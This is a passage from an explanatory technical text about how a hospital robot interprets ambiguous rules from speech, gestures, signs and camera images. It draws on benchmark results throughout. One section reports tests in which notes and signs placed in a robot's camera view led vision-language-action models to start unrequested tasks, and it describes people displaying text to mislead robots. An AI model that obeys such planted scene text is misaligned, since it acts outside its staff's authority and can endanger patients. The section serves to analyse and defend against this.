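A program that labelled every instruction ambiguous would score 52.5%. Five further models scored between 47.7% and 50.1%, mostly because they labelled nearly every instruction clear. LLaVA-Video tended to label instructions ambiguous. A robot using a model that labels nearly everything clear would often guess which bed the nurse meant, while one using LLaVA-Video would question most of her clear instructions.

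AmbiVer's lead over LLaVA-3D is small and depends on weighting missed ambiguities and false alarms equally. LLaVA-3D detected more of the ambiguous instructions but also raised more false alarms. The comparison with Qwen3-VL is better evidence for AmbiVer's design, because AmbiVer uses a model from that family for its final judgment. Qwen3-VL detected 27.5% of the instance ambiguities from eight video frames. AmbiVer, using merged objects and a top-down view, detected almost twice as many but still missed nearly half.

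Some of the bias towards "clear" may come from the scoring. When a model replied in words instead of the required digit, a program searched the reply for "clear" before it searched for "unclear". If the program also matches parts of words, it would score "The instruction is unclear" as unambiguous. The program also scored replies it couldn't interpret as unambiguous.

Training on the benchmark helped considerably. On 2,131 test instructions from 54 other scenes, LLaVA-NeXT-Video rose to 82.8%, the highest score among the trained models compared with AmbiVer. AmbiVer scored 84.8%, a lead of about 43 instructions. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* describes how the other models were trained but not whether AmbiVer was, so it is unclear what raised AmbiVer's score so far above 66.2%. In a further test without training, on seven scenes from another dataset, AmbiVer scored 71.5% and the next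 best model 64.1%. Most of those instructions were clear, so always answering "clear" would have scored 64.3%.

These figures probably overstate how well the same software would do on a ward. Three people labelled each instruction as ambiguous or not, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes borderline cases. For example, people might disagree about whether a second bed, two metres further from the glass, is also "by the window".

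The benchmark also counts some vagueness as ambiguity. It labels "Move the chair near the table" as spatially ambiguous when several chairs are near the table. "Near" doesn't depend on the observer's position, so asking where the speaker is standing would not resolve the instruction.

### Turning "by the window" into a test

AmbiVer uses a vision-language model to judge relations such as "by the window". LIMP, the system presented in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), calculates them instead. It uses a language model to write each description as a chain of tests. The nurse's bed would become `bed::isnextto(window)`. A longer description, "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove", becomes `yellow_cabinet::isabove(fridge::isnextto(stove))`.

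LIMP detects every bed and window in earlier images of the building and places them on a 3D map. It represents each object by one point, taken from the centre of its outline in the image. If $B$ is the set of beds and $W$ the set of windows, it keeps

$$\{\,b \in B : \text{isnextto}(b,w)\ \text{is true for at least one } w \in W\,\}$$

The test `isnextto` is true when two points are closer together than a fixed threshold, so the number of beds that match depends on this hidden value. Suppose the beds are 1.5 m and 4.2 m from the window, measured between these points. No bed matches with a threshold of 1 m, one matches with 2 m, and both match with 5 m. A person might also mean "the bed nearest the window", which picks out one bed at any distance unless two tie for nearest.

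LIMP then connects the objects to temporal logic. It compiles the instruction's formula into a machine with numbered states, like the monitor for the cleaner's rule, and plans one transition at a time. For each transition, it marks the points within a set distance of the relevant objects. A point is a goal if being there advances the task, forbidden if being there violates the formula or leads to the wrong state, and neutral otherwise. The same bed can therefore be forbidden at one stage and a goal at the next, as in "Stay clear of the bed by the window until you have delivered the linen, then collect the tray from it."

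The link is only as good as the formula. One of Quartey and colleagues' examples tells the robot to take a green plush toy to a whiteboard and "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". LIMP's formula is

$$\Diamond(A \wedge \Diamond(B \wedge \Diamond(C \wedge \neg D \wedge \Diamond E)))$$

Here $A$ means being near the toy, $B$ picking it up, $C$ being near the whiteboard, $D$ being near the other robot and $E$ releasing the toy. The formula forbids $D$ only when $C$ is true, so the robot could brush past the other robot on its way and still satisfy the formula. The speaker almost certainly wanted the robot to keep away from the other one for the whole trip.

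On 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with conditions about order, LIMP produced a correct plan for 79%, while two planners that relied on the language model alone each did so for 38%. On 25 instructions with complicated wording but simpler structure, LIMP scored 76% and one of the other planners scored 96%. All three used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so a newer model might change the comparison. LIMP assumes that nothing moves between mapping and driving, so if a porter swapped the beds during that time, the robot would protect the wrong one.

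LIMP shows the user its list of descriptions and asks whether they match what she meant. The nurse could truthfully approve "bed next to window" even if the map marks the wrong bed. Quartey and colleagues also provide a 3D view of the located objects, which would be better to show her.

### Whose left?

Suppose the nurse had said, "Stay clear of the bed on the left." She is standing at the far end of the aisle, facing the robot as it comes in. Her left is the robot's right, so they would pick different beds.

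The viewpoint from which a listener judges "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind" is the *frame of reference*. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, compare three that English speakers use:

- the speaker's or camera's own viewpoint
- the viewpoint of the person being addressed
- the viewpoint of the object itself, such as a car, whose left side stays its left side wherever the speaker stands

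In the aisle, applying the nurse's rule to the wrong bed takes the robot closer to the patient than ignoring the rule would. With a 1 m buffer and the filter's extra 0.25 m, the robot has a lane 0.3 m wide on the side away from the bed it has identified. If that is the wrong bed, the lane runs beside the right one, and the robot passes with a gap of at most 30 cm. Without the rule, it could have driven down the middle with a gap of 65 cm.

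Software can detect this kind of ambiguity with simple geometry if it knows where both parties are. Let an observer stand at $(p_x, p_y)$ and face in direction $\phi$, measured anticlockwise from the $x$-axis. The distance of an object at $(q_x, q_y)$ to the observer's left is

$$s = -\sin\phi\,(q_x - p_x) + \cos\phi\,(q_y - p_y)$$

A negative value means the object is on the right. With the robot at $(0,0)$, facing along the $y$-axis ($\phi = 90°$), and one bed at $(-1.35,\,4)$, $s$ is 1.35 m, so the bed is on the robot's left. For a nurse at $(0,\,8)$ who faces the robot ($\phi = -90°$), $s$ is −1.35 m, so the same bed is on her right. When the signs differ, the robot can detect that "left" has two readings. If she gave the rule over an intercom, the robot doesn't have her position and should treat "left" as unresolved.

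LIMP measures left and right from the origin of its map, regardless of who is speaking or where the robot has since moved. Quartey and colleagues justify this by noting that English speakers usually describe a scene relative to a viewer. But English speakers have in mind a person in the room, and the map's origin could be down the corridor.

Vision-language models tended to answer from the camera's viewpoint. Lee and colleagues tested nine of them on computer-generated scenes in which a ball moved in a circle around objects such as a car, a bed or a dog, with a person standing nearby. The models answered questions such as "Is the ball to the left of the car?", sometimes with the viewpoint stated. When the question specified the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and the best model 86%. When it specified the person's or the object's viewpoint, every model scored close to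 the 50% expected from guessing. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the results show that a model may not answer from the viewpoint stated in its prompt, and a robot's designers can test whether it does before relying on it.

Languages also differ in how "in front of" applies to an object that has no front of its own. For an English speaker, a bucket in front of a round table is on the side nearer the speaker. Hausa speakers commonly give the table the same forward direction as their own, so the bucket would be on the far side. Tamil speakers commonly rotate the viewer's directions by 180 degrees, which puts the bucket on the near side but swaps left and right. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o applied the English convention in both Hausa and Tamil. In a hospital whose staff speak several languages, a translated rule could likewise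 be applied to the wrong side of an object.

The simplest remedy is to avoid words whose meaning depends on where someone is standing. Descriptions such as "by the window" and "bed 2" keep their meaning from one end of the aisle to the other, so the robot should use them when it reads a rule back.

### Pointing at "this" and "there"

A nurse can point to a bed and say "Stay clear of this one" instead of describing it. The robot's camera has to see her arm, and its software has to match the gesture to the moment she says "this". The software can then extend a line from her eye or shoulder through her hand and look for what the line meets.

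A pointing gesture is easier to interpret when the person also names the kind of object. If she says "this bed", the software only has to choose the bed closest to the line of her arm, and two beds 2.7 m apart leave plenty of room for error. "Don't go there" names no object, so the software has to find where the line meets the floor, and a small change in the angle of the arm moves that point a long way.

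Suppose the line starts at a shoulder 1.4 m above the floor and the nurse points at a wet patch at distance $d$. The line should slope downwards at the angle $\theta = \arctan(1.4/d)$. If the software estimates the slope as $\varepsilon$ too shallow, it places the patch at

$$d' = \frac{1.4}{\tan(\theta - \varepsilon)}$$

For a patch 3 m away, $\theta$ is 25°, and an error of 5° moves the estimate to 3.8 m, 0.8 m too far. For a patch 6 m away, $\theta$ is 13°, and the same error moves the estimate to 9.8 m, 3.8 m too far. Doubling the distance makes the error almost five times as large. A sideways error of 5° would shift the point by only about 0.3 m at 3 m and 0.5 m at 6 m.

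The robot should therefore stretch the zone along the direction of pointing instead of drawing a circle. It could also move closer to the person or, if the camera can see water near the line, use the water's edge. Even a perfectly estimated line identifies only a point, so the robot still has to get the size of the area from the image, a default or another question.

### Places that have to be outlined

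A cleaner can avoid the problem by taping off the wet floor and telling the robot to keep out of the taped area. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for such rules. The system is an early form of Safe-Lang, which often stopped the robot in Feng and colleagues' comparison because the areas it marked as forbidden were too large.

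The user says, for example, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." An open-vocabulary detector receives the current image and every command so far, and draws a box around each match. The software uses depth readings to project the boxes onto the floor and adds them to the failure set:

$$\hat F_{t+1} = \hat F_t \cup \text{floor area of the new boxes}$$

The formula only adds forbidden areas, so if the detector makes a mistake in one frame, or the cleaner takes the tape down, the area stays forbidden until another part of the software removes it.

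Next, the system calculates the positions and headings from which the robot could no longer avoid the failure set, and the safety filter keeps it out of those states. Recalculating everything after each sentence would be slow, so the system starts from the previous answer, most of which is still correct. In one simulated test, the update took 3 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 3 m in that time, so a rule that arrives just before the robot reaches the tape comes too late. In that case, the filter steers the robot out of the forbidden area as quickly as possible.

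A real wheeled robot using a planner with an ordinary map drove straight through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. With the new rule and the filter, the robot went around the area and took 26.2 seconds. A third version, which gave the rule to the planner but had no filter, planned around the tape and then hit an obstacle. Santos and colleagues report whether each version obeyed the rule but give no success rate over repeated runs, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often.

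The wording of a rule can also change the area the software marks. In a test in a simulated living room with an exercise corner, the software marked 0.83 times the true area when the user said "floormat and weights". When the user said "exercise station", it marked 4.04 times the true area, which covered most of the room. The detector can outline a floormat and weights, but "exercise station" describes what people do there and doesn't specify where the area ends. In a hallway with a rug, all the wordings gave areas of about the right size.

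The ratio compares only sizes, so a zone in the wrong place could still score 1. The overlap between the marked and true areas was fairly low in both scenes, because the software ignored pixels beyond a set distance from the robot. Santos and colleagues found that this cutoff had little effect on driving, since the robot mostly needs information about the floor nearby. The cutoff would matter more to a planner choosing between two corridors, because the tape in one might not be on the map yet.

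### Why "without" can fail

Suppose the nurse says, "You may pass close to the bed without a patient." The robot has to identify the bed by the absence of a patient. Many open-vocabulary detectors build on image-text models such as CLIP, which often handle such phrases badly.

CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, $v$, and a phrase into another, $t$. If both have length one, the score for how well they match is the product $t \cdot v$. Training raises this score for pictures and captions that belong together. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so the model can do well by matching the nouns and ignoring small words such as "no". "Bed with a patient" and "bed without a patient" can then end up with nearly the same numbers. For any image,

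$$\lvert t_1 \cdot v - t_2 \cdot v \rvert \le \lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert$$

If the two phrases are close together, they get almost the same score for every picture. An occupied bed may even match the second phrase better than an empty bed does, because only the occupied bed contains both things the phrase mentions.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about images. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right description 82% of the time when that description said what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it said what the image didn't contain. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. CLIP did worse than chance because it tended to choose sentences that named visible objects, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. Larger models of the same kind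 did no better, and neither did NegCLIP and ConCLIP, which other researchers had trained specifically on language structure and on negation, respectively. The paper's own remedy was to train CLIP on millions of artificial captions that contain negation, which raised recall on negated searches by 10%.

Models that generate text have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions about images, each a negated version of an existing question. The models did much worse on these than on the originals. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so a designer can't assume that a somewhat larger model will handle "not" better.

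A *vision-language-action model* turns an image and an instruction into movements without an explicit constraint in between, so a mistake about which object a rule refers to can directly affect how the robot moves. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in ten simulated scenarios, with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. One widely used model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 2.6% of simulated runs and 12.4% of runs on real tasks.

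Li and colleagues then added small trainable layers to the model and left the rest unchanged. The new layers detect a negated instruction and shift its internal representation towards that of a permitted one, such as "place the hamburger on the plate". Success rose to 88.5% in simulation and 88.8% on real tasks. Training requires a list of permitted alternatives for each negated instruction, so these results don't show how the model would handle a new kind of exclusion. A standing rule such as "Never go near that bed" may not have a permitted alternative.

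A robot that uses explicit constraints can keep negation away from the image model. For "Don't go under the desk", the translator records the prohibition and the detector searches only for "desk". For "the bed without a patient", the software can search for beds and patients separately and subtract:

$$\{\text{beds}\} \setminus \{\text{beds with a patient}\}$$

But with subtraction, a missed detection can remove a restriction the robot should follow. If a blanket hides the patient from the detector, the software counts the occupied bed as empty and lets the robot pass close to it. The software should therefore remove a bed's margin only after the camera has had a clear view of the whole mattress.

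## Combining words and images that do not agree

The robot needs both the nurse's sentence and a view of the room to find the bed she meant. A second kind of input can remove possible meanings of a rule, but it can also add some. The *interpretation set* contains all the constraints that a combination of words, sound and images could reasonably mean. Counting its members before and after a new input shows whether the input has narrowed or widened the set.

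If the robot's map lists two beds and the nurse says, "Stay clear of the bed," the interpretation set has two members, one for each bed. If the camera then shows that one bed is gone, one member remains. If she instead types "Stay clear of the bed by the window" from her office, the words alone describe a single bed, so the set has one member. It gains a second when the camera shows two beds by that window.

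When an instruction mentions "the bed" and the camera shows two, the robot is better off treating both as possible meanings. The ambiguity existed before the camera revealed it, and a robot relying on the instruction alone could have protected the wrong bed without any sign of a problem. An image can also wrongly rule out a possible meaning, for example when a curtain hides one of the beds.

Each separate ambiguity in an instruction multiplies the number of possible constraints. If the speaker could mean either of two beds, and "clear" has two possible meanings, there are four possible constraints. A gesture that settles which bed the speaker meant would leave two. Without that gesture, if the rule might end either with this trip or with the shift, there would be eight.

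### Four readings in one aisle

In the case with four constraints, either bed could be the one "by the window", and "clear" could mean not touching the bed or staying 1 m away from it. Let $x$ be the distance in metres from the edge of bed 1 to the robot's centre as it drives along the aisle. The robot is 0.5 m wide and must not hit either bed, so $x$ must always lie between 0.25 and 1.55.

| Reading | Permitted $x$ | Room for the robot's centre |
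|---|---|---|
| Don't touch bed 1 | 0.25 to 1.55 | 1.3 m |
| Don't touch bed 2 | 0.25 to 1.55 | 1.3 m |
| Stay 1 m from bed 1 | 1.25 to 1.55 | 0.3 m |
| Stay 1 m from bed 2 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.3 m |
| All four at once | none | none |

Staying 1 m from one bed takes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 m of the 1.8 m aisle. Staying 1 m from both takes 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 m, which is 0.7 m wider than the aisle. The robot can therefore get through if it follows any one reading, but not if it follows all of them at once.

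The first two rows are identical because the robot avoids collisions with both beds anyway. The software therefore has four constraints but only three different behaviours to choose from, and it would waste the nurse's time by asking which bed not to touch.

If $S_i$ is the safe set under reading $i$, the robot obeys all $n$ readings only while it stays inside

$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n$$

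The software should look for a route there first. In an aisle 2.7 m wide, it would find a lane with 0.2 m to spare, and the robot could make its delivery even if it was unclear which bed the nurse meant.

### Choosing when no route satisfies every reading

In the 1.8 m aisle, the robot can follow the most probable reading or the strictest one, weigh the readings by the harm a mistake would do, or wait. To compare these options, suppose there is a 70% chance that the nurse meant bed 1 and, independently, an 80% chance that the nurse meant a distance of 1 m.

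The most probable reading is then "stay 1 m from bed 1", at 56%. The robot follows it and passes within 30 cm of bed 2. This path also satisfies both no-contact readings, so the robot does what the nurse wanted unless she meant "stay 1 m from bed 2", which has a probability of 24%.

Following the strictest reading resolves only some disagreements. It can settle a vague distance, but not which bed the nurse meant. One reading is stricter than another if its safe set lies entirely inside the other's. "Stay 1 m from bed 1" is stricter than "don't touch bed 1", so a cautious designer can choose it. But "stay 1 m from bed 1" and "stay 1 m from bed 2" each allow paths that the other forbids, so neither is stricter.

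A compromise can be worse than either choice. If the robot drives down the middle, it passes 65 cm from each bed and breaks the nurse's 1 m rule whichever bed she meant. The chance that it obeys her falls to 20%. However, the robot stays farther from the nearest patient in the middle than it would in either side lane, so the middle could still be the least harmful route if the danger rises steeply at short range.

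The robot can compare expected losses by multiplying the probability of each mistake by the harm it would cause. Suppose the patient in bed 2 has a drip line that the robot could catch. Passing close to bed 2 has a 24% chance of going wrong, and passing close to bed 1 has a 56% chance. The robot should therefore prefer to pass close to bed 1 if a mistake at bed 2 would be more than 56/24, or about 2.3, times as harmful. The hospital has to supply the harm figures, because neither the sentence nor the image contains them.

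Waiting satisfies every reading if the robot waits somewhere they all allow, such as the entrance to the aisle. It is useful when another camera view or the nurse is likely to provide new information. If no new information comes, waiting has the same effect as enforcing every reading, and the linen is never delivered.

### When two sources conflict

Two sources conflict when they support different rules or different facts, whereas an ambiguous rule has several possible readings. Which source ranks higher in a conflict should depend on what the sources disagree about. For example, a nurse can reliably tell a robot what she wants, but not where a bed stands to the nearest ten centimetres. Designers sometimes use a fixed ranking instead, such as always putting speech above vision.

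A nurse says, "The aisle is free," while a wet-floor sign stands in it. Both can be right, since she may mean that it is free of trolleys, and the sign is about water. The robot can then follow both by using the aisle and avoiding the wet area. The two conflict only if she says that the floor is dry. In that case, the robot has a reason to believe her if she has the authority to lift the restriction, because her statement is recent and the sign may be hours old.

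A robot's map from this morning shows a bed beside the window, but its camera now shows the bed across the room. If an object is on wheels, a clear, recent view of its position should normally override the map. Robots don't always rely on the current view. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object in a simulated scene, leaving the instruction unchanged. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

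These models have no explicit map, but what they learned in training acts like an outdated one. Inside $\pi_{0.5}$, the object's name was linked most strongly to the part of the image where the object now stood, yet the arm usually went to the old place. The researchers then blocked connections inside the model and counted successful reaches by a stricter standard. There were 29 with nothing blocked, 0 when they blocked the route by which the instruction acts through the image, and 64 when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement. The model was using the new position, but the habit triggered by the words usually outweighed it. Evidence that a model has located an object therefore doesn't show that the robot will act on that location.

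The current image can also correct a bad route. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a walking robot that uses a vision-language model to assign risks to the things in view. On a hike around a Swiss lake, the planned path ran into the water in several places, and the labels from the camera image kept the robot on the trail. An operator still had to stop it once as it approached the water's edge.

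Speech and gesture can conflict, as when a nurse says "the bed by the window" but points at the other bed. She may have misspoken, or she may have been waving to a colleague. If her words clearly describe one bed and her arm clearly points at the other, the robot should keep both in its set of possible interpretations rather than average their positions, which would put the protected zone in the aisle between the beds.

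There is little evidence on how robots act when words and images disagree. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models by inserting pictures of gestures, signs and notes into their camera images. When a gesture indicated one task and the written instruction named another, no model completed the task the gesture indicated. This result is a poor guide to how a robot on a ward would respond to a nurse who speaks and points at the same time, because the gestures in the test were pictures laid over the camera image.

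*A rule about something the camera cannot see.* The nurse mentions a bed in the corner, and the detector finds none. Failing to detect an object is weak evidence that it is absent, because the detector may have missed it or something may be hiding it. Let $p$ be the probability that the bed is there before the robot looks, and $d$ the chance that the detector finds it if it is. If the detector never reports a bed that isn't there, then

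$$P(\text{bed is there} \mid \text{not detected}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 90% after the nurse speaks. With a detection rate of 85%, an unsuccessful look lowers $p$ to 57%. If a curtain covers part of the bed and reduces the detection rate to 40%, an unsuccessful look lowers $p$ only to 84%. If the curtain hides the bed completely, the detection rate is zero and $p$ stays at 90%.

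Some rules depend on facts a camera can't confirm, such as which patient has an infection. An image without visible signs of infection shouldn't count against such a rule.

In one of ROAM's failures, on a 10.1 km mountain descent, the vision-language model reported a fence in front of a construction site, but the segmentation program didn't mark the fence correctly, so the robot walked into it. If one program identifies a hazard and another can't locate it, the software should treat the hazard as present at an unknown position and slow the robot down.

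A robot policy may also carry on when an instruction names something that isn't there. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight vision-language-action models 1,413 impossible tasks. Some instructions named an absent object, while others contradicted themselves, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. The models completed the original task at least 17 percentage points less often than with a valid instruction. But when they failed, they often still moved towards the original object along much the same path, so failing to finish an impossible task doesn't necessarily mean refusing it. Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help, and some then did worse on valid tasks. A separate program should therefore check that the objects in a rule exist before the robot moves.

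### Which written words count as rules

Text that a camera picks up varies in relevance and authority. "Caution: wet floor" applies to anyone who crosses the room, but "Stop" on a visitor's T-shirt is irrelevant. A note on a trolley reading "Robot, take this to the basement" is addressed to the robot, but the writer may have had no right to give the robot a job. Someone may also display text to mislead a robot, which is one more reason for its software to treat words in an image as information about the scene, not as commands.

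A hospital could register the signs its robots must obey, such as wet-floor and no-entry signs, and let each one add a restriction in its own area. Unregistered text could make the robot slow down or alert staff. As with spoken rules, only staff should be able to lift a restriction. The robot should take a task from text in the scene only if a member of staff has told it to follow that text, as in "Follow the signs to radiology." Using signs for directions is legitimate, though *SignNav*, a 2026 paper on indoor navigation, describes it as underexplored.

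Qian and colleagues measured, under three conditions, how often each model completed the task that a visual cue indicated. Their tests show why the robot needs a rule about authority even when it has no task.

| Instruction to the robot | Completed the task indicated by the cue |
|---|---|
| "Follow the visual cue" | 0% to 61.2%, depending on the model |
| A different task | 0% for every model |
| None | 32.2% to 60.1%, depending on the model |

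A robot waiting for its next job could therefore start one because of a sign. Qian and colleagues caution that the zeros in the second row may partly reflect how poorly the models follow cues in general. Even without being obeyed, conflicting cues made the models complete the instructed task 2 to 13 percentage points less often than they did with no cue in view.

The researchers also told a real robot arm to stack cups while a note reading "STOP" was in view. They report that the arm's results were consistent with their simulations, in which the instruction always took priority. Their benchmark counts ignoring the note as correct because nobody had authorised it. On a hospital ward, though, a handwritten "STOP" taped across a doorway might be a vital safety rule. Ignoring it would then be a dangerous failure, and the image alone doesn't show which case applies.

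Authorisation doesn't make a task safe. In six simulated scenes with hazards, one model told to follow the cue completed the hazardous task in 13.3% of runs. A rule from an approved sign still has to pass through the safety filter.

### Which input the models follow

Adding images can reduce accuracy even when they weren't chosen to conflict with the words. In *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek (2025) used recorded conversations in which people guided a remote robot through a disaster scenario while a hidden operator controlled it. They created a dataset called SCOUT++ by matching more than 11,000 video frames to the commands and the robot's actions, then tested how well several programs classified the instructions. GPT-4 using text alone was more accurate than a neural network trained on the text. When given the matching images as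 well, GPT-4 was less accurate than with text alone and often gave vague or invented answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the classification may have depended mostly on the words, so the result doesn't show that images would hurt a newer model or a task that depends on the scene.

When an image and its accompanying text contradict each other, some models mostly follow the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models on questions about images, each accompanied by a short text. In one condition, the text supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table gives results for 1,000 questions about everyday photographs. The last column covers only cases where the image and text disagreed and the answer matched one of them.

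| Model | Accuracy with the image only | Accuracy with wrong text added | Share of answers that followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", but the name fits some models much better than others. Qwen2-VL-7B, the most accurate model on images alone, lost about 35 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet lost nothing. Qwen2-VL-7B's low share in the last column is misleading because the measure leaves out answers that match neither source. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text changed its preference by less than three points, so a prompt instruction is a weak safeguard. All these models are now at least two generations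 old.

A newer analysis questions whether the models trust text too much in the first place. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. Their formula is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the image's. $e_T$ measures how far the text alone shifts those odds. $e_V$ measures the same for the image, and is negative when the image shifts the odds towards its own answer. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how strongly the model uses each source when it has both, and $\pi_0$ is its bias between the two answers when it has neither source.

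The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the texts to vary the strength of each source. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted the answers when both were damaged. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the four models in the main test, and 69% for the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse, so the models were blending the two sources.

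With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the text stated the answer and the image had to be interpreted. The model Qwen3.5-4B weighted text only about two-thirds as heavily as images. On photographs of real-world scenes, however, its text evidence was 2.9 times as strong as its image evidence, so it still favoured the text, which contributed almost twice as much as the image (0.675 × 2.88 = 1.94).

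A model is sometimes right to follow the text because, as *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) points out, a clear document should outweigh an image that the model can barely make out. For the hospital robot, a sharper picture of the sign could help more than an instruction to trust the camera. Barua and colleagues used small models and questions with two competing answers, so their weights don't apply to a robot. Their method could still be used on one, because it needs only the model's answers when given the text alone, the image alone, both together and neither.

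Robot policies often have the opposite bias and follow the scene instead of the words. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object the robot could see and reach. In six real scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the requested one in 10.8%. For a second model, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 51.7% of simulated tasks when given no instruction.

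Models' tendency to follow the image over the words comes largely from training. In many robot datasets, each arrangement of objects goes with a single task, so a model can learn what to do from the image alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared two sets of simulated tasks. In one set, ten tasks shared the same scene and only the words told them apart. In the other, the layout alone identified the task. When the experimenters replaced the instruction with one from another task, the model OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of runs in the first set and at most 1% in the second. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the figures were 97% and 28%.

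A further experiment complicates this explanation. The experimenters painted a coloured square on every training image to identify the task, which should have made the words unnecessary. The retrained model still obeyed a conflicting instruction in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a model trained without the square. It had already learned to use the words, and it kept using them after the square was added. A designer therefore can't predict which input a robot will follow just by checking which inputs are redundant in its training data.

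### What a fair comparison has to control

In LIBERO-Plus, a set of robustness tests, small changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%, while changes to the wording of instructions lowered it by about 25 percentage points. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that such a difference doesn't by itself show that a model underuses language. Evaluators first have to control for how strong each change is, whether the altered input keeps its meaning, and how much task information each input provides.

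Rewording "Stay clear of the bed" as "Keep away from the bed" will not change the behavior of a robot that understands both sentences, or of one that ignores words altogether. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, which would cause problems for any robot that relies on vision to steer. Jiang and colleagues' test is more informative because the new instruction asks for a different action, so a robot that understands it must behave differently.

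The order of the inputs can also affect the result. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) counts how often 13 models switch their preference when the image and text swap places. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) adds that the instruction must stay in the same position during the swap, because moving it along with the evidence can itself change the result.

Success rates can also hide what the robot was trying to do. According to *DeRail* (2026), a robot given the wrong image sometimes completes a task by bumping into the right object, and a robot given the wrong instruction may visibly attempt its usual task and fail. Evaluators therefore have to look at the robot's path as well as its success rate.

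Extra inputs can still make a robot safer. In a campus trial, Miki and colleagues deliberately shifted the planned path into some bushes. A robot that relied only on the measured shape of the ground followed the path and got stuck, while ROAM found a way round. When they laid a mannequin on the path, the shape-only robot stepped on its leg, while ROAM labelled it "human" and avoided it. These are single demonstrations without success rates, but the robots clearly behaved differently because the images showed what the objects were, which the ground measurements did not.

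In SCOUT++, by contrast, the images may have added little that GPT-4 needed for the classification. A hospital could check whether its own images help by running each rule with the words alone, the image alone, both in agreement, and both in conflict. If the failure set from the agreeing inputs is less accurate than the one from the words alone, the image is reducing accuracy even when it agrees with the words.

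## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

After combining the nurse's words with its camera images, the robot may still have several possible interpretations of her rule, or one that is only probably right. It can then drive, ask her a question or refuse the trip. If it refuses, it has to refuse the trip and not the rule, because a robot that rejected the rule would drive on without the restriction.

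*Conformal prediction* builds a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if the set has one answer and asks if it has more. Another method, minimum expected loss, weighs each possible mistake by its probability and severity, as in the earlier choice of which bed to pass closely.

Both methods need a number for the language model's confidence in each possible answer. Engineers can read the probability that the model assigns to its next token (a fragment of text), ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer comes back, or ask the model to state a probability. Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and numbers obtained in these ways are not necessarily calibrated. Conformal prediction works even if they are not, but minimum expected loss relies on calibrated probabilities.

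### Building a set of answers

Suppose the hospital has kept nine past instructions for which a nurse later confirmed the right bed. The model's confidence in the right bed was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The software subtracts each number from one, which gives error scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.

For $N$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

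$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It calls this score $\hat q$ and puts every answer with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$ into the set. With a target of 80%, $k$ is 8, $\hat q$ is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.35.

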